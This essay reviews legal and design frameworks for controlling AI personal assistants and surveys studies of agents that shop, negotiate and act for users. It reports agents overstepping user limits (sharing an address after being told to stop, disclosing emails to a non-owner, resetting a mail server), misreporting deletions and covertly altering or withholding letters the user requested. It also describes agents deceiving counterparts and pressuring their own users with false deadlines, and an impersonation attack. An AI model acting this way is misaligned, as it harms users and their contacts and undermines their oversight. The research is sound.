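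The envelope resembles the moral operational design domain, except that a particular person grants it and has to answer for it. This works well for a company that deploys an AI agent. It is less fair to someone like Robb, who would have to answer for the five times Muse gave out his address after he had told it to stop. A better version for personal assistants would make the user responsible for the purposes and limits they chose, and a named person at the provider responsible for keeping the assistant within them.

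Publishing the user's name would also be a poor remedy for a man who complained that a stranger had learned where he lived. A reference number that the provider could trace would be enough.

### Proving what an assistant may do

Third parties can benefit from limits on an assistant's authority only if they can check those limits. An assistant that logs in to its user's account looks just like the user, so a buyer or a website can't tell whether the user or the assistant is acting, or what the assistant is authorized to do.

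One technical solution is a signed credential, which works roughly as follows:

1. A body that can vouch for the user, such as their bank, issues a short digital document. It identifies the user and the assistant, lists the permitted actions and limits, and gives an expiry date.
2. The issuer signs the document with a secret cryptographic key.
3. A website uses the matching public key to confirm who issued the document and that nobody has altered it. It then refuses any request that goes beyond the limits.
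4. If the assistant brings in a helper, the helper gets a credential with the same limits or tighter ones.
5. To revoke the authority, the issuer cancels the credential, and websites check for cancellations before they accept it. Short expiry dates limit the damage if a website fails to check.

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues treat reliable identities for AI agents as part of the groundwork for accountability. They cite co-author Tobin South's work on identity management and work by Samuele Marro and colleagues on "permission manifests", in which a website states what it allows visiting AI agents to do.

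Muse already uses a narrow form of limited authority for payments. According to Meta, the payment service Link can generate a card that works only once, which hides the user's real card details. A shop can tell that the card is valid, but not whether the user wanted the item being bought.

Checking identities also protects the assistant against impostors. Cheong and colleagues describe tests by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which someone gained administrator access to an AI agent just by copying its owner's display name in a new channel. Ordinary code that required a signed credential would have stopped the impostor.

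But a credential proves only that the user granted some authority, not that they understood it. If Muse had carried a valid credential for "automatic replies to buyers", it could still have sent Robb's address to Usman.

### Does the analogy hold?

Cheong and colleagues think AI agents aren't ready to be legal agents. An anonymous conference submission on Cheong's website, *Agents Aren't Agents*, makes many of the same arguments in similar words, so the two papers are best treated as one source.

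One objection in *Agents Aren't Agents* is that agency law assumes two parties, while many parties shape what an AI assistant does. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds tools and hidden instructions, and the user types a request. The user may not even be the principal. The paper points out that a customer who asks an airline's own AI agent to book a cheap flight is at best a third party dealing with the airline.

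*Agents Aren't Agents* concludes by elimination that the provider is the legal agent. Software can't be a legal agent because it isn't a legal person. It can't be the provider's subagent either, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it. That leaves the provider, which is fully responsible for what its software does. People already deal with organisations this way. For example, someone who sells a house through an estate agency doesn't need to know which employee wrote the listing.

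Cheong and colleagues object that a provider's safety rules would still divide the assistant's loyalty. This objection seems less serious, since a human agent has no duty to obey unlawful instructions either. An assistant can refuse to help its user commit fraud without being disloyal, but it would be disloyal if it steered the user towards a worse deal because the provider earned a commission.

A second objection is that AI agents can't perform the duties. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, one AI agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than its owner called the request urgent. Another said it had deleted names that were still in the session's working context. A third reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. These are failures of loyalty, disclosure and care without any bad motive. Cheong and colleagues also cite an evaluation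 of 14 leading AI agents in which reliability had not improved as much as accuracy over 18 months.

Models are improving, so the exact failure rates will soon be out of date. A more lasting problem is that nobody has settled what counts as competent conduct for an AI agent. Licensing exams, court cases and professional bodies developed such standards for lawyers and brokers over decades, but benchmarks only rank models against each other. If providers bore the duty of care, courts and regulators could begin with clear failures, such as an assistant that offers less than its user's stated minimum.

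Liability also can't deter software, which has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Cheong and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem, because agency law uses human agents' self-interest to keep them loyal. Liability could still deter the provider, which has money and a reputation and can change the product. But proving which company in the chain caused a failure is difficult, and *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers under pressure might discard records or split up a system to spread the risk. Cheong and colleagues therefore suggest strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for certain kinds of harm. They would also shift the burden of proof to companies that control the evidence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive already combines strict liability for defective products with presumptions that help claimants who lack information.

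The objection about contracts is harder to answer. Placing the duties on the provider achieves little if the provider can remove them in its terms of service. Parties can usually modify an agent's duties by agreement, and users accept providers' terms without any real chance to negotiate. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that a provider can ask users to approve an assistant's actions afterwards and then present a harmful result as the user's own decision.

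Legislators can prevent this by making some duties impossible to waive. California requires talent agencies to hold a licence and forbids them from sharing fees with the employers they deal with, and American law imposes special duties on investment advisers. But no comparable statute covers most of the work that personal assistants do, such as managing email and selling household goods. The best reply to this objection is therefore to propose new laws.

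In the meantime, Cheong and colleagues want providers to state plainly that their products are not fiduciaries, meaning they have no legal duty of loyalty to the user. This would correct a false impression that the word "agent" encourages, but it would not change the user's protection.

The analogy to agency law fails if the software has to be the agent, but it works much better if the provider is the agent and the law sets minimum duties.

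### What a mandate would have changed in the keyboard sale

If Robb had given a neighbour his standard reply, which included the pickup address, and told him always to answer buyers, the neighbour would probably have had authority to send Usman the address. Agency law is less clear about the disclosure that alarmed Robb most than about much of what followed.

A sensible neighbour would have asked whether Robb was free before agreeing to a pickup, or at least told him that Usman was coming. The duty of disclosure requires an agent to volunteer the facts that matter. This strengthens the requirement of transparency, because under supervision users have to look for information or answer a request.

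The neighbour would also have been wrong to write "Yep, I'm here!" in Robb's name, because agents are expected to deal honestly with third parties as well as with their principals. Going below Robb's minimum price on the other item would have breached the duty of obedience.

A simple test for intervention is whether the user's mandate still authorizes the action. Meta promises that "each yes covers only what you approved" and that users can withdraw access whenever they want. Once Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address, it no longer had authority to do so, regardless of what he had originally permitted. Software outside the model should then have stopped Muse from sharing the address.

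Usman's position is stranger. Apparent authority protects people who reasonably believe that an agent may act for someone else, but he didn't know that an agent was involved at all. One of the identifiers that Kolt discusses would have told him. (Whether a deal made in this way binds the user is a separate question.)

The mandate also gives the user more grounds for challenging what the assistant did. Robb could have asked whether each action was authorised and served his interests, and whether Muse had kept him informed. Kolt mentions the possibility of presuming an AI agent disloyal until it explains how its actions helped the user. It would be better to require the provider to give that explanation from its records. If Meta had owed Robb an agent's duties, it would have had to explain why nobody told him that a buyer was on the way.

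## The case that adequate control may be out of reach

A mandate gives a user control only if the user can transfer their power to act to the assistant. Milano and Nyholm (2024), in *Advanced AI Assistants That Act on Our Behalf*, question whether users can transfer some of their "agential powers" in this way. Google DeepMind's study of advanced assistants had asked what kind of assistants people want. Milano and Nyholm think a more basic question is whether such assistants are feasible given ordinary ethical and legal requirements, partly because of concerns about liability.

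An agential power, on a natural reading, is the ability to perform acts that count as your own, such as making a promise or giving consent. Some of these acts are hard to delegate. After the failed keyboard pickup, the buyer, Usman, received an apology in Matt Robb's name before Robb knew there was anything to apologise for. A secretary can pass on an apology that the boss wants to make, but Robb had no regret to convey, so it is doubtful that he apologised at all.

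Buying is different, because people have bought through representatives for centuries and the authority to do it is easy to state. In an example from Tech Policy Press, a digital credential records that X may spend up to €100 on behalf of Y. The ethical problem would hardly go away if the software were instead seen as a tool that the user acts through, with no power passing to it, because users would then be performing acts they know nothing about.

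Milano and Nyholm's doubt therefore applies most strongly to personal acts, even when little money is involved, and much less to an assistant that only books flights.

### Risk that grows with autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make a separate claim about danger, which could be true even if users could transfer all their powers. The four researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They rank systems by how much the model decides:

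1. The program simply prints the model's output.
2. The model chooses between paths that a developer wrote.
3. The model picks a tool and the inputs to give it.
4. The model decides which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product marketing, industry surveys and case studies, and asked how greater autonomy affects 14 values. For some, such as efficiency, they found both possible benefits and risks. For privacy, safety and security, they found that the risks grow as users give up control. Steps that seem safe individually can combine to cause harm. Up to level 4, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code could create security holes that nobody foresaw.

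"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues against building such agents because full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. It favors semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

Mitchell and colleagues reason from documents. They didn't count accidents at each level or compare agents' mistakes with those people make on the same tasks. Their most vivid evidence is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked other warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is an excellent reason to keep humans involved in nuclear war, but it provides little evidence about low-stakes tasks such as selling a keyboard.

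The meaning of "fully autonomous" also matters. Mitchell and colleagues define it as being able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". That last phrase excludes an agent that can write any code inside a secure sandbox. Without it, the definition would cover coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale whose top level is a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control, and reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Meta's Muse is not fully autonomous under either definition, because a separate program can block its actions.

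A ban on full autonomy would therefore not affect today's personal assistants. The claim that each extra bit of autonomy adds risk is more relevant, because Meta and OpenAI have both been reducing how often their assistants ask for permission. Providers can choose otherwise because, as Feng and colleagues argue, autonomy is a design decision. Limited autonomy is a sensible middle course, but it covers a very wide range of designs, and everything that went wrong in the keyboard sale happened within that range.

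### Giving up control to gain it

Di Nucci (2020), in *The Control Paradox*, observes that people often introduce technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear that the machines are taking control away. Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, quotes his summary, "in order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it", and distinguishes control over a process from control over its outcome. A traveller whose assistant searches every airline has a better chance of getting the right flight, but no longer decides where to look.

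Constantinescu writes about avatars, AI replicas that speak and act as a particular person. Users have so little control over what an avatar does from moment to moment that it may be unfair to hold them responsible for the result. They can still be responsible if they understand the technology, can veto what the avatar does and control the outcome, and if the model is personalised to them. Muse wrote to Usman as if it were Robb, though it isn't an avatar in the full sense. Robb had misunderstood the permission and had no chance to veto "Yep, I'm here!", so he failed to meet at least two of these conditions.

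The paradox looks less puzzling when we separate the levels at which a person can have control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose control of a minor goal but keep control of the larger one it serves. For example, someone who no longer chooses the airline can still make sure they reach Lisbon by noon.

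Chin and colleagues say this requires, among other things, that people can change their goals and that the system can sense what is happening, decide what to do and act. Robb changed his goal when he told Muse to stop giving out his address, but Muse gave it to five of his friends anyway, so he had lost control over more than the details.

Di Nucci doesn't oppose delegation. In an earlier paper, *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014), Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argued that a lack of direct, conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines. They thought the hard task was finding the limits of sustainable delegation. The paradox applies to every kind of delegation, including electing politicians, so it can't show that AI assistants are especially hard to control.

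Kuilman and colleagues warn that people who rely heavily on an assistant become attractive targets for hackers and for companies that could profit from influencing its choices. Delegating leaves users worse off if they give up control over the process and then lose control over the outcome too. This danger grows with the number of accounts an assistant can use, so it mainly concerns general-purpose assistants.

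### A job without a description

Kuilman and colleagues tried to turn the four properties of meaningful human control into design requirements for personal assistants, but got stuck on the first, an explicit domain. For a general-purpose assistant, they argue, nobody knows how large the domain is, whom the assistant will deal with, or who gets to decide. Without agreed duties, there is also no standard for judging whether the assistant does its job well.

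This claim is too strong for simple errands. Kuilman and colleagues themselves describe a bad human secretary who keeps buying the wrong tickets and gets the boss the wrong visa. Anyone could recognise the same failures in an AI assistant.

The negotiation example is more convincing. An assistant that bargains greedily might accept a well-paid job with no career prospects. If everyone's assistant bargains greedily, the total benefit from all their contracts may fall, and some users may bear most of the loss. But an assistant that cares about everyone's welfare might do badly against a greedy one, and its user could excuse a harmful deal as serving the greater good. Here, the missing standard is a real problem, because users, providers and the rest of society want different things.

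One reply is that human assistants don't have a fixed domain either. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* argues that whether it is wise to delegate to an AI agent depends on the task and the controls, as it does when a manager delegates to an employee. The comparison does show that an open-ended job can be manageable.

A human assistant takes on some of the responsibility for delegated work, but *When AI works, employees worry* points out that employees who hand work to an AI system remain accountable for the result and may go on worrying about work they are no longer doing. Organisations also limit how many people one manager supervises. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that the right limit depends on the goal and the domain, and that sensitive tasks may justify more expensive oversight. A user whose assistant is running 30 errands at once has no such limit. The comparison with human assistants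 would be much stronger if providers accepted part of the responsibility and restricted how much an assistant could do unsupervised.

A better reply is to define the domain task by task. A provider could write rules for common errands, starting with shopping, and have the assistant ask the user about anything else. This would turn one general assistant into a collection of narrower ones and remove some of the flexibility that people want.

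The remaining difficulty is that errands interact. Storing a pickup address and answering buyers automatically are each harmless, but together they sent a stranger to Robb's building. A provider with rules for 20 errands has 190 pairs to consider, plus combinations of three or more. It could start with the pairs that involve money, private data or promises to other people. The undefined domain is therefore a serious objection to an assistant that is allowed to do anything, but a fairly weak one to an assistant that handles a few well-understood errands.

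### One standard, unequal control

Users also differ in how well they can understand an assistant and step in. Kuilman and colleagues point to differences including knowledge, temperament, cultural background and environment. They conclude that a single standard of meaningful human control could leave some people with less control than others, or even reduce the control they already have.

Suppose a provider releases an approval screen once 95 out of 100 testers can say what approving would commit them to. If 10 million people then used it and failed at the same rate, 500,000 of them would approve things they didn't understand, and the provider could still report that the screen had passed. People who read slowly or have little experience with software would probably be overrepresented among those 500,000.

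An assistant may serve privacy-conscious people worse, even if they understand it perfectly, because the less they tell it, the less information it has about their reasons.

This argument applies to narrow assistants as well as general ones, but it should compare the control people have with an assistant to the control they have without one. Someone who struggles to read a phone contract already has little control over it. Mitchell and colleagues mention an agent that could help a blind person navigate busy staircases, and that person might gain far more control than the average user. Such gains are worthwhile even if they are unequal, unless one person's gain disadvantages another, as it can in a negotiation, or people who would rather not use an assistant have to get one to keep up.

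Kuilman and colleagues see drawbacks in every remedy. Giving everyone the same tool favours people with the time and social connections to learn it, while giving people different tools means deciding whose lives to improve most. Restricting the most capable users could be unfair and would probably require heavy regulation. Different tools seem the least bad option, at least for the controls themselves. A provider could offer simpler screens and longer cancellation periods, and test them on the people most likely to struggle instead of relying on an average.

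### Enhancement for everyone, or in the right direction

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that this kind of technology may give users "a leg up". Kuilman and colleagues compare this promise to human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's abilities. They distinguish "ubiquitous enhancement", which benefits everyone, from "directional enhancement", which takes a person where they want to go.

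An assistant could plan every user's day in ten-minute blocks, which would be highly efficient but which many of them would hate. It could also suit its users perfectly while making life harder for everybody else. Kuilman and colleagues give the example of someone who enjoys washing clothes by hand. A washing machine does this person no harm if they still have time to wash by hand. But if everyone now expects them to spend that time on something else, the machine has made their life worse.

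In *AI agents* (2025), an interview published by LMU Munich, the philosopher Benjamin Lange says he expects people who can afford assistants and know how to use them to gain an advantage over others. He also worries that users who say "My AI agent suggested it, and I agreed" may only be confirming what sounds plausible.

Directional enhancement has much more to do with control. An assistant that efficiently leads its user towards a life they don't want has failed to respond to their reasons, even if they approved every step. Ubiquitous enhancement is mainly about fairness. Few technologies benefit everyone, and a rich user can have excellent control over their assistant while a poorer neighbour has no assistant at all.

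Kuilman and colleagues accept that enhancement for everyone may not be feasible, but they don't say that control is impossible. They conclude that designers can't yet turn the idea of control into firm requirements, because too much about the assistants' duties and purposes is still undecided.

### What wide use settles

Much of this scepticism predates the products. Kuilman and colleagues called their description of assistants speculative, and in September 2025 Lange still thought that telling an assistant "Do my to-dos for the week" was science fiction. A year later, millions of people had Muse accounts. Companies can evidently build assistants that run errands, and many people want them. Providers now also have records of what users ask for, which should make the domain easier to define.

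Milano and Nyholm's question remains open, because a product can be popular and still fail to meet ethical or legal requirements. The fact that people use an assistant also doesn't show that they control it. Robb was an active Muse user on the night of the failed pickup and would have counted towards any adoption figure. Some people may also use an assistant only because their colleagues or competitors do.

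*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that students using the general-purpose agent OpenClaw were surprised when it wrote files or sent emails without warning. The paper compares this to earlier aviation research, in which cockpit automation confused its operators by taking correct but unexpected actions. A user may be happy with such an action and keep using the assistant, even though they had no chance to prevent it.

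Users' sense of control isn't a reliable guide either. The same paper cites research by Adam and colleagues suggesting that people feel more in control when they start the delegation themselves, as Robb did by tapping "Allow Always".

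## Whose reasons should the assistant follow?

People can feel in control of an assistant without having settled what they want from it. Suppose Priya has told her assistant that she wants to cook more. She has the same curry delivered four nights a week, but would choose something else if she knew how much salt was in it. On Tuesday evening she types "sort out dinner". Her stated preference, what she says she wants, points to a bag of groceries. Her revealed preference, what her behaviour shows, points to the curry. Her informed preference, what she would want if she knew the facts and had time to think, points to a different restaurant.

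The four views of control disagree here. The tracking condition requires the assistant to respond to the relevant reasons, which could be any of these. Under supervision, Priya gets whatever she approves. A human agent with a mandate would start from her instruction and try to interpret it sensibly. Sceptics doubt that anyone can say in general which preference should take priority.

Stated preferences, behaviour and informed preferences are all unsafe guides. People leave a lot out of what they say, and their behaviour reflects habit as well as desire. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an AI agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste perfectly, but he presumably had little use for a second one. Nobody can observe an informed preference, so the assistant has to guess it.

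### Good surprises and errors

Kuilman and colleagues contrast an assistant that acts on an idealised picture of its user with a "digital twin" that copies the user's present desires. The idealised version may find things the user would never have thought of, but its choices, like the noon flight that Ines's assistant picked, are harder to check. If it books Priya a slow train when she expected a flight, she can't tell from her screen whether it chose the train because she works well on trains or by mistake.

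She may then accept a bad choice because she assumes the assistant knows her better than she knows herself. She can still stop the assistant, but she can't tell when she should.

The digital twin is easier to check, because Priya knows why the curry has arrived again. But the twin may be slow to reflect changes in her tastes, and it can trap her in a routine. Each reorder strengthens that routine by adding to the record from which the assistant learns that she likes curry.

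The trade-off is milder when the user only lacks a fact. The assistant can tell Priya about the salt in one line and let her decide. Guesses about her character, such as whether she really means to cook more, are much harder to deal with because no single fact would settle them.

### When the past outvotes the present

An assistant with a long memory of its user may treat a new instruction as a lapse. Yang (2026) tested this on six widely used models in *When History Overrides Intent*. Each model spent ten rounds advising a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. The executive then reversed course without giving a reason, in most versions by asking for an email that offered Alex the job back.

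Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the requested document in only 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 supplied it in all 45. Without the earlier conversation, the five models Yang could still test wrote what the user asked for in all 130 trials, so that conversation caused the failures. Some models wrote the document but changed it. Of the 197 documents they delivered, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, such as an added apology.

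A second test produced worse results. A founder talked through a stock market listing with the model, decided to keep the company private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. Forty-five withheld the email, and 36 included one that announced a pause or delay instead.

Yang then studied what people do when this happens. In a fictional investment scenario, 360 participants worked with a scripted assistant on a letter supporting a startup. Later they all decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the change. Forty-five of the 60 sent it, and 11 of those 45 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. In this group, 11.7% sent a letter that cancelled the investment, compared with 88.3% of those whose assistant complied.

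One result partly supports the assistant's guess. Even when the assistant complied, 26 of 60 participants later said they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it, so their wish at the time was less settled than it looked. But that is a reason to raise the question openly, and doing so can deter people from acting. When the assistant asked whether participants wanted to hear its opinion first, only 60.7% went on to send a letter. Whether that is a loss depends on how many of the others were right not to send one.

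The money was fictional, and participants could request changes to the letter but couldn't edit it themselves. Because Yang scripted the substitution, the 75% who sent the letter are evidence of how people respond to a substitution. The tests on models are better evidence of how readily assistants make substitutions.

### Which choices do models leave to the user?

For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future by acting. They gave each of 25 models 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours. Another AI model scored each answer, starting from ten points and deducting some for each listed fault it found.

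| Behaviour | The simulated user's message | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Weighs an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, against something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Contains one false claim among many facts | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
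| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The newest models in the test did much better at asking questions, scoring between 62% and 81%. They included GPT-5 and Grok 4, which are well over a year old, so the averages are a poor guide to current products.

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall and scored highest (59.5%) on leaving important decisions to the user, but they scored lowest (25.1%) on respecting unusual values. Models from xAI showed the opposite pattern, with 17.8% on decisions and 52.0% on values. Training a model to protect users from rash choices may also make it more likely to correct their values.

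The scores depend on contestable judgments about whose preference counts. The scoring follows the user's stated preference when it penalises a model for steering a palindrome lover towards the money, but overrides it when it penalises a model for making a decision that an exhausted user has begged it to make. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about agency and discourage anyone from using the results as a leaderboard.

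Their check with human raters, in which 468 people assessed 900 of the answers, supports this caution. The AI judge's agreement with the average human score was 0.583 (1 is perfect agreement), while individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.320. The AI judge seems adequate, but people don't share a clear standard for it to apply. The tests also cover only single chat messages, whereas an assistant that acts over weeks has many more chances to steer someone.

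### From one person's interests to everyone's

Assistants also differ in how many people they serve. A personal assistant works only for its user, a semi-personal one for a small group such as a family, and an impersonal one for everybody. Kuilman and colleagues imagine an assistant that never offers its user plane tickets because other people's interests outweigh the user's wish to arrive quickly. The user doesn't have meaningful human control over that assistant, though somebody else may.

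They suggest that the user may be more at fault when a highly personalised assistant goes wrong, because the user shaped its behaviour, whereas the designer may be more at fault for an impersonal one. This seems right if the user wrote the instructions, but unfair if the assistant built its profile from years of clicks and never showed it to the user.

Serving only the user has a drawback too, as an invented example shows. Ana wants to buy Ben's bicycle, which is worth 200 euros to her and 100 to him, so a sale creates 100 euros of value for them to share. Each has an assistant that can bargain either openly or greedily, and a greedy assistant bluffs and threatens to walk away. Two open assistants agree on a price of 150 euros. When a greedy assistant faces an open one, the greedy assistant's user gets 80 of the 100 euros. Two greedy assistants agree on 150 half the time, and otherwise their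 talks fail and nobody gains. The table gives the average gains in euros, with Ana's first.

| | Ben's assistant is open | Ben's assistant is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant is open** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **Ana's assistant is greedy** | 80, 20 | 25, 25 |

Whatever Ben's assistant does, Ana gains more if hers is greedy (80 instead of 50, or 25 instead of 20). The same is true for Ben. So both choose greedy assistants and get 25 euros each, when they could have had 50 each.

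Both assistants are following their users' reasons perfectly, and both users could intervene at any time. But if Ana alone tells her assistant to be open, she loses another 5 euros. Escaping the trap takes either a rule that binds both sides, such as a marketplace ban on false threats, or the prospect of dealing with each other again. The trap would not hold if talks between greedy assistants collapsed more than 60% of the time, because each user would then do better by being open with a greedy opponent than by being greedy too.

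### What happened when assistants bargained

In some experiments, AI agents have bargained too weakly for their users. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* had AI buyers negotiate with an AI seller and measured how much of the available value each buyer won for its user. The buyers closed almost every deal, but usually near the highest price the user would have paid. Telling them to fight for the user helped only somewhat. GPT-5.4 improved most, and its share of the available value rose by 12 percentage points.

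Lack of skill doesn't fully explain this, because Gemini 3 Flash did badly as a buyer even though the seller ran on the same model. The seller always made the first offer, at a price above the buyer's limit, which may have influenced the rest of the negotiation.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in a larger simulated market, where AI assistants shopped for up to 100 customers among 300 businesses. When the researchers gave the assistants ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers. But the models took the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Those models are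 old now, and the customers were simulated, so the researchers could not ask them whether they objected to the assistants' choices.

A user's involvement can make an assistant bargain harder. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In one version, the AI agent received a full description of its user's preferences. In another, it could consult a simulated user, who also had to consent to the final deal. Consultation raised the user's payout by an average of 13.7%, but there was no gain when the user only wrote messages like "I'll leave it to you".

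The largest gains came in two games, one about a single price and one about splitting $100, where more for one side means less for the other. Pan and colleagues found no significant gain in two games where both sides could benefit by swapping items they valued differently. Much of the extra money therefore probably came from the other side.

Consultation also roughly doubled misbehaviour towards the other side, such as inventing rival buyers. In 14.3% of games, the AI agent misled or pressured its own user. One agent told its user that it would close the deal unless they objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Neither kind of misbehaviour was associated with better payouts.

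In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), by contrast, the AI was good for the whole group. The study's 243 participants played bargaining games in groups of three and could use an AI model as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. The model's proposals created more total value than the players' own, but players who received its advice often changed or ignored it and made ordinary human trades instead. Delegation did better because players didn't revise the model's proposals, although the evidence that it benefited the individual user was only suggestive. The game's payoffs were also fixed, so players had few private reasons to change a proposal. In ordinary life, a user may edit a proposal because of information the assistant doesn't have.

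### Did users notice a worse deal?

Anthropic tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, AI agents interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded on their behalf for a week without consulting them again. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of the four versions, each employee had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more and saved buyers $2.45. These differences are substantial because the median price was only $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, so the choice of model mattered more than what users said about tactics.

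Users of the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus scored 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku scored 4.06. The survey also showed participants their results from all four markets, without saying which model had acted for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

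That 17–11 split could easily be chance, but a sample of 28 is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus. Some people may not have cared about $3 when they were glad to clear out a cupboard. The result is still a problem for any system that relies on complaints, because people can't contest a bad deal that looks fair to them.

### Friends, strangers and the provider

An assistant that reads its user's messages also reads what other people wrote. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* describes a hypothetical user called Layla, whose assistant asks how she feels after last night's argument with a relative. Layla doesn't remember leaving the microphone on. The relative is worse off, because they have no settings to change and may not know the assistant exists.

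The same is true of a friend who writes to Layla about a divorce. Layla can let the assistant into her account, but she can't consent for her friend. The friend's claim has limits, since human secretaries read their employers' letters too. A reasonable rule would let the assistant use a message for purposes the sender would expect, such as putting a dinner invitation in the calendar. It would keep details of the divorce out of the assistant's long-term memory and the provider's training data.

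The provider has its own interests. Privacy International points out that Google and Meta make their money from advertising, and expects advertising to be central to the business of AI assistants. When Layla's assistant suggests boxing equipment, she wonders whether the products are good or just promoted, but she is short of time and buys them anyway. An assistant can also steer people by which options it shows and how much effort each one takes.

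Following informed preferences makes this problem worse, because the assistant can justify almost any sponsored product as what Layla "really" wants, and she has no easy way to disagree. The duty of loyalty would forbid such steering, but it can't be enforced unless someone detects the steering. If Anthropic's employees missed differences of a few dollars, shoppers would probably miss a small commission.

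An auditor could check whether an assistant follows its provider's reasons instead of its user's by running the same 1,000 shopping requests twice, once with a commission for the provider on certain products and once without. The user's reasons are identical in both runs. If the assistant recommends those products more often when the provider earns a commission on them, it is responding to the provider's reasons.

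### What each view would need to show

Supporters of tracking need to show that an assistant can tell a change of mind from a lapse. In Yang's tests, the executive never explained the reversal. A useful next experiment would have the executive give a good reason in some runs, a poor one in others and none in the rest, and check whether the models respond differently. Supporters also need a rule for when the relevant reasons belong to different people, as with Layla and her friend.

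Better supervision should lead to fewer wrong letters than in the original experiment, where 45 out of 60 people sent one. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a line added above the draft, such as "You asked to cancel; this letter suspends", and count how many people still send the wrong letter. They would also have to show that users' edits to good proposals reflect something the users care about.

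The agency-law view needs evidence that a legal duty changes what assistants recommend. Auditors could look for this evidence by running the commission test before and after a law takes effect. The view also needs an account of what a loyal assistant may do to other people, because two perfectly loyal assistants could leave Ana and Ben with 25 euros each.

Sceptics need to show that these conflicts arise even in simple errands. Someone who needs printer ink probably has much the same stated, revealed and informed preference. Of the participants Anthropic asked, 46% said they would pay for an agent like the one they had used. The sceptical case is much stronger for decisions about health, careers and friendships, where people often say one thing, do another and might want a third if they knew more.

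## Can users notice and stop an assistant's mistakes?

An assistant that misjudges what its user wants does little harm if the user catches the mistake in time. In Yang's experiment, most people sent the altered cancellation letter, though it was the only thing they had to check. A personal assistant may leave its user dozens of web pages, messages and small choices to check.

### Checking finished work

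*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with AI agents.

In the first study, participants started three errands at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Participants and the agent together still got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium in 10 of 12. In the most common aquarium error, which affected six people, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated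 it. Three of the six noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with clickable evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart and 65% with the checklist. Each format was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of that gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan for finding a price and still read the wrong one.

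The last study built the checklist into the tool's normal display. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers, using the old display for four and the new one for the other four. Accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) with the old display to 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new one. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

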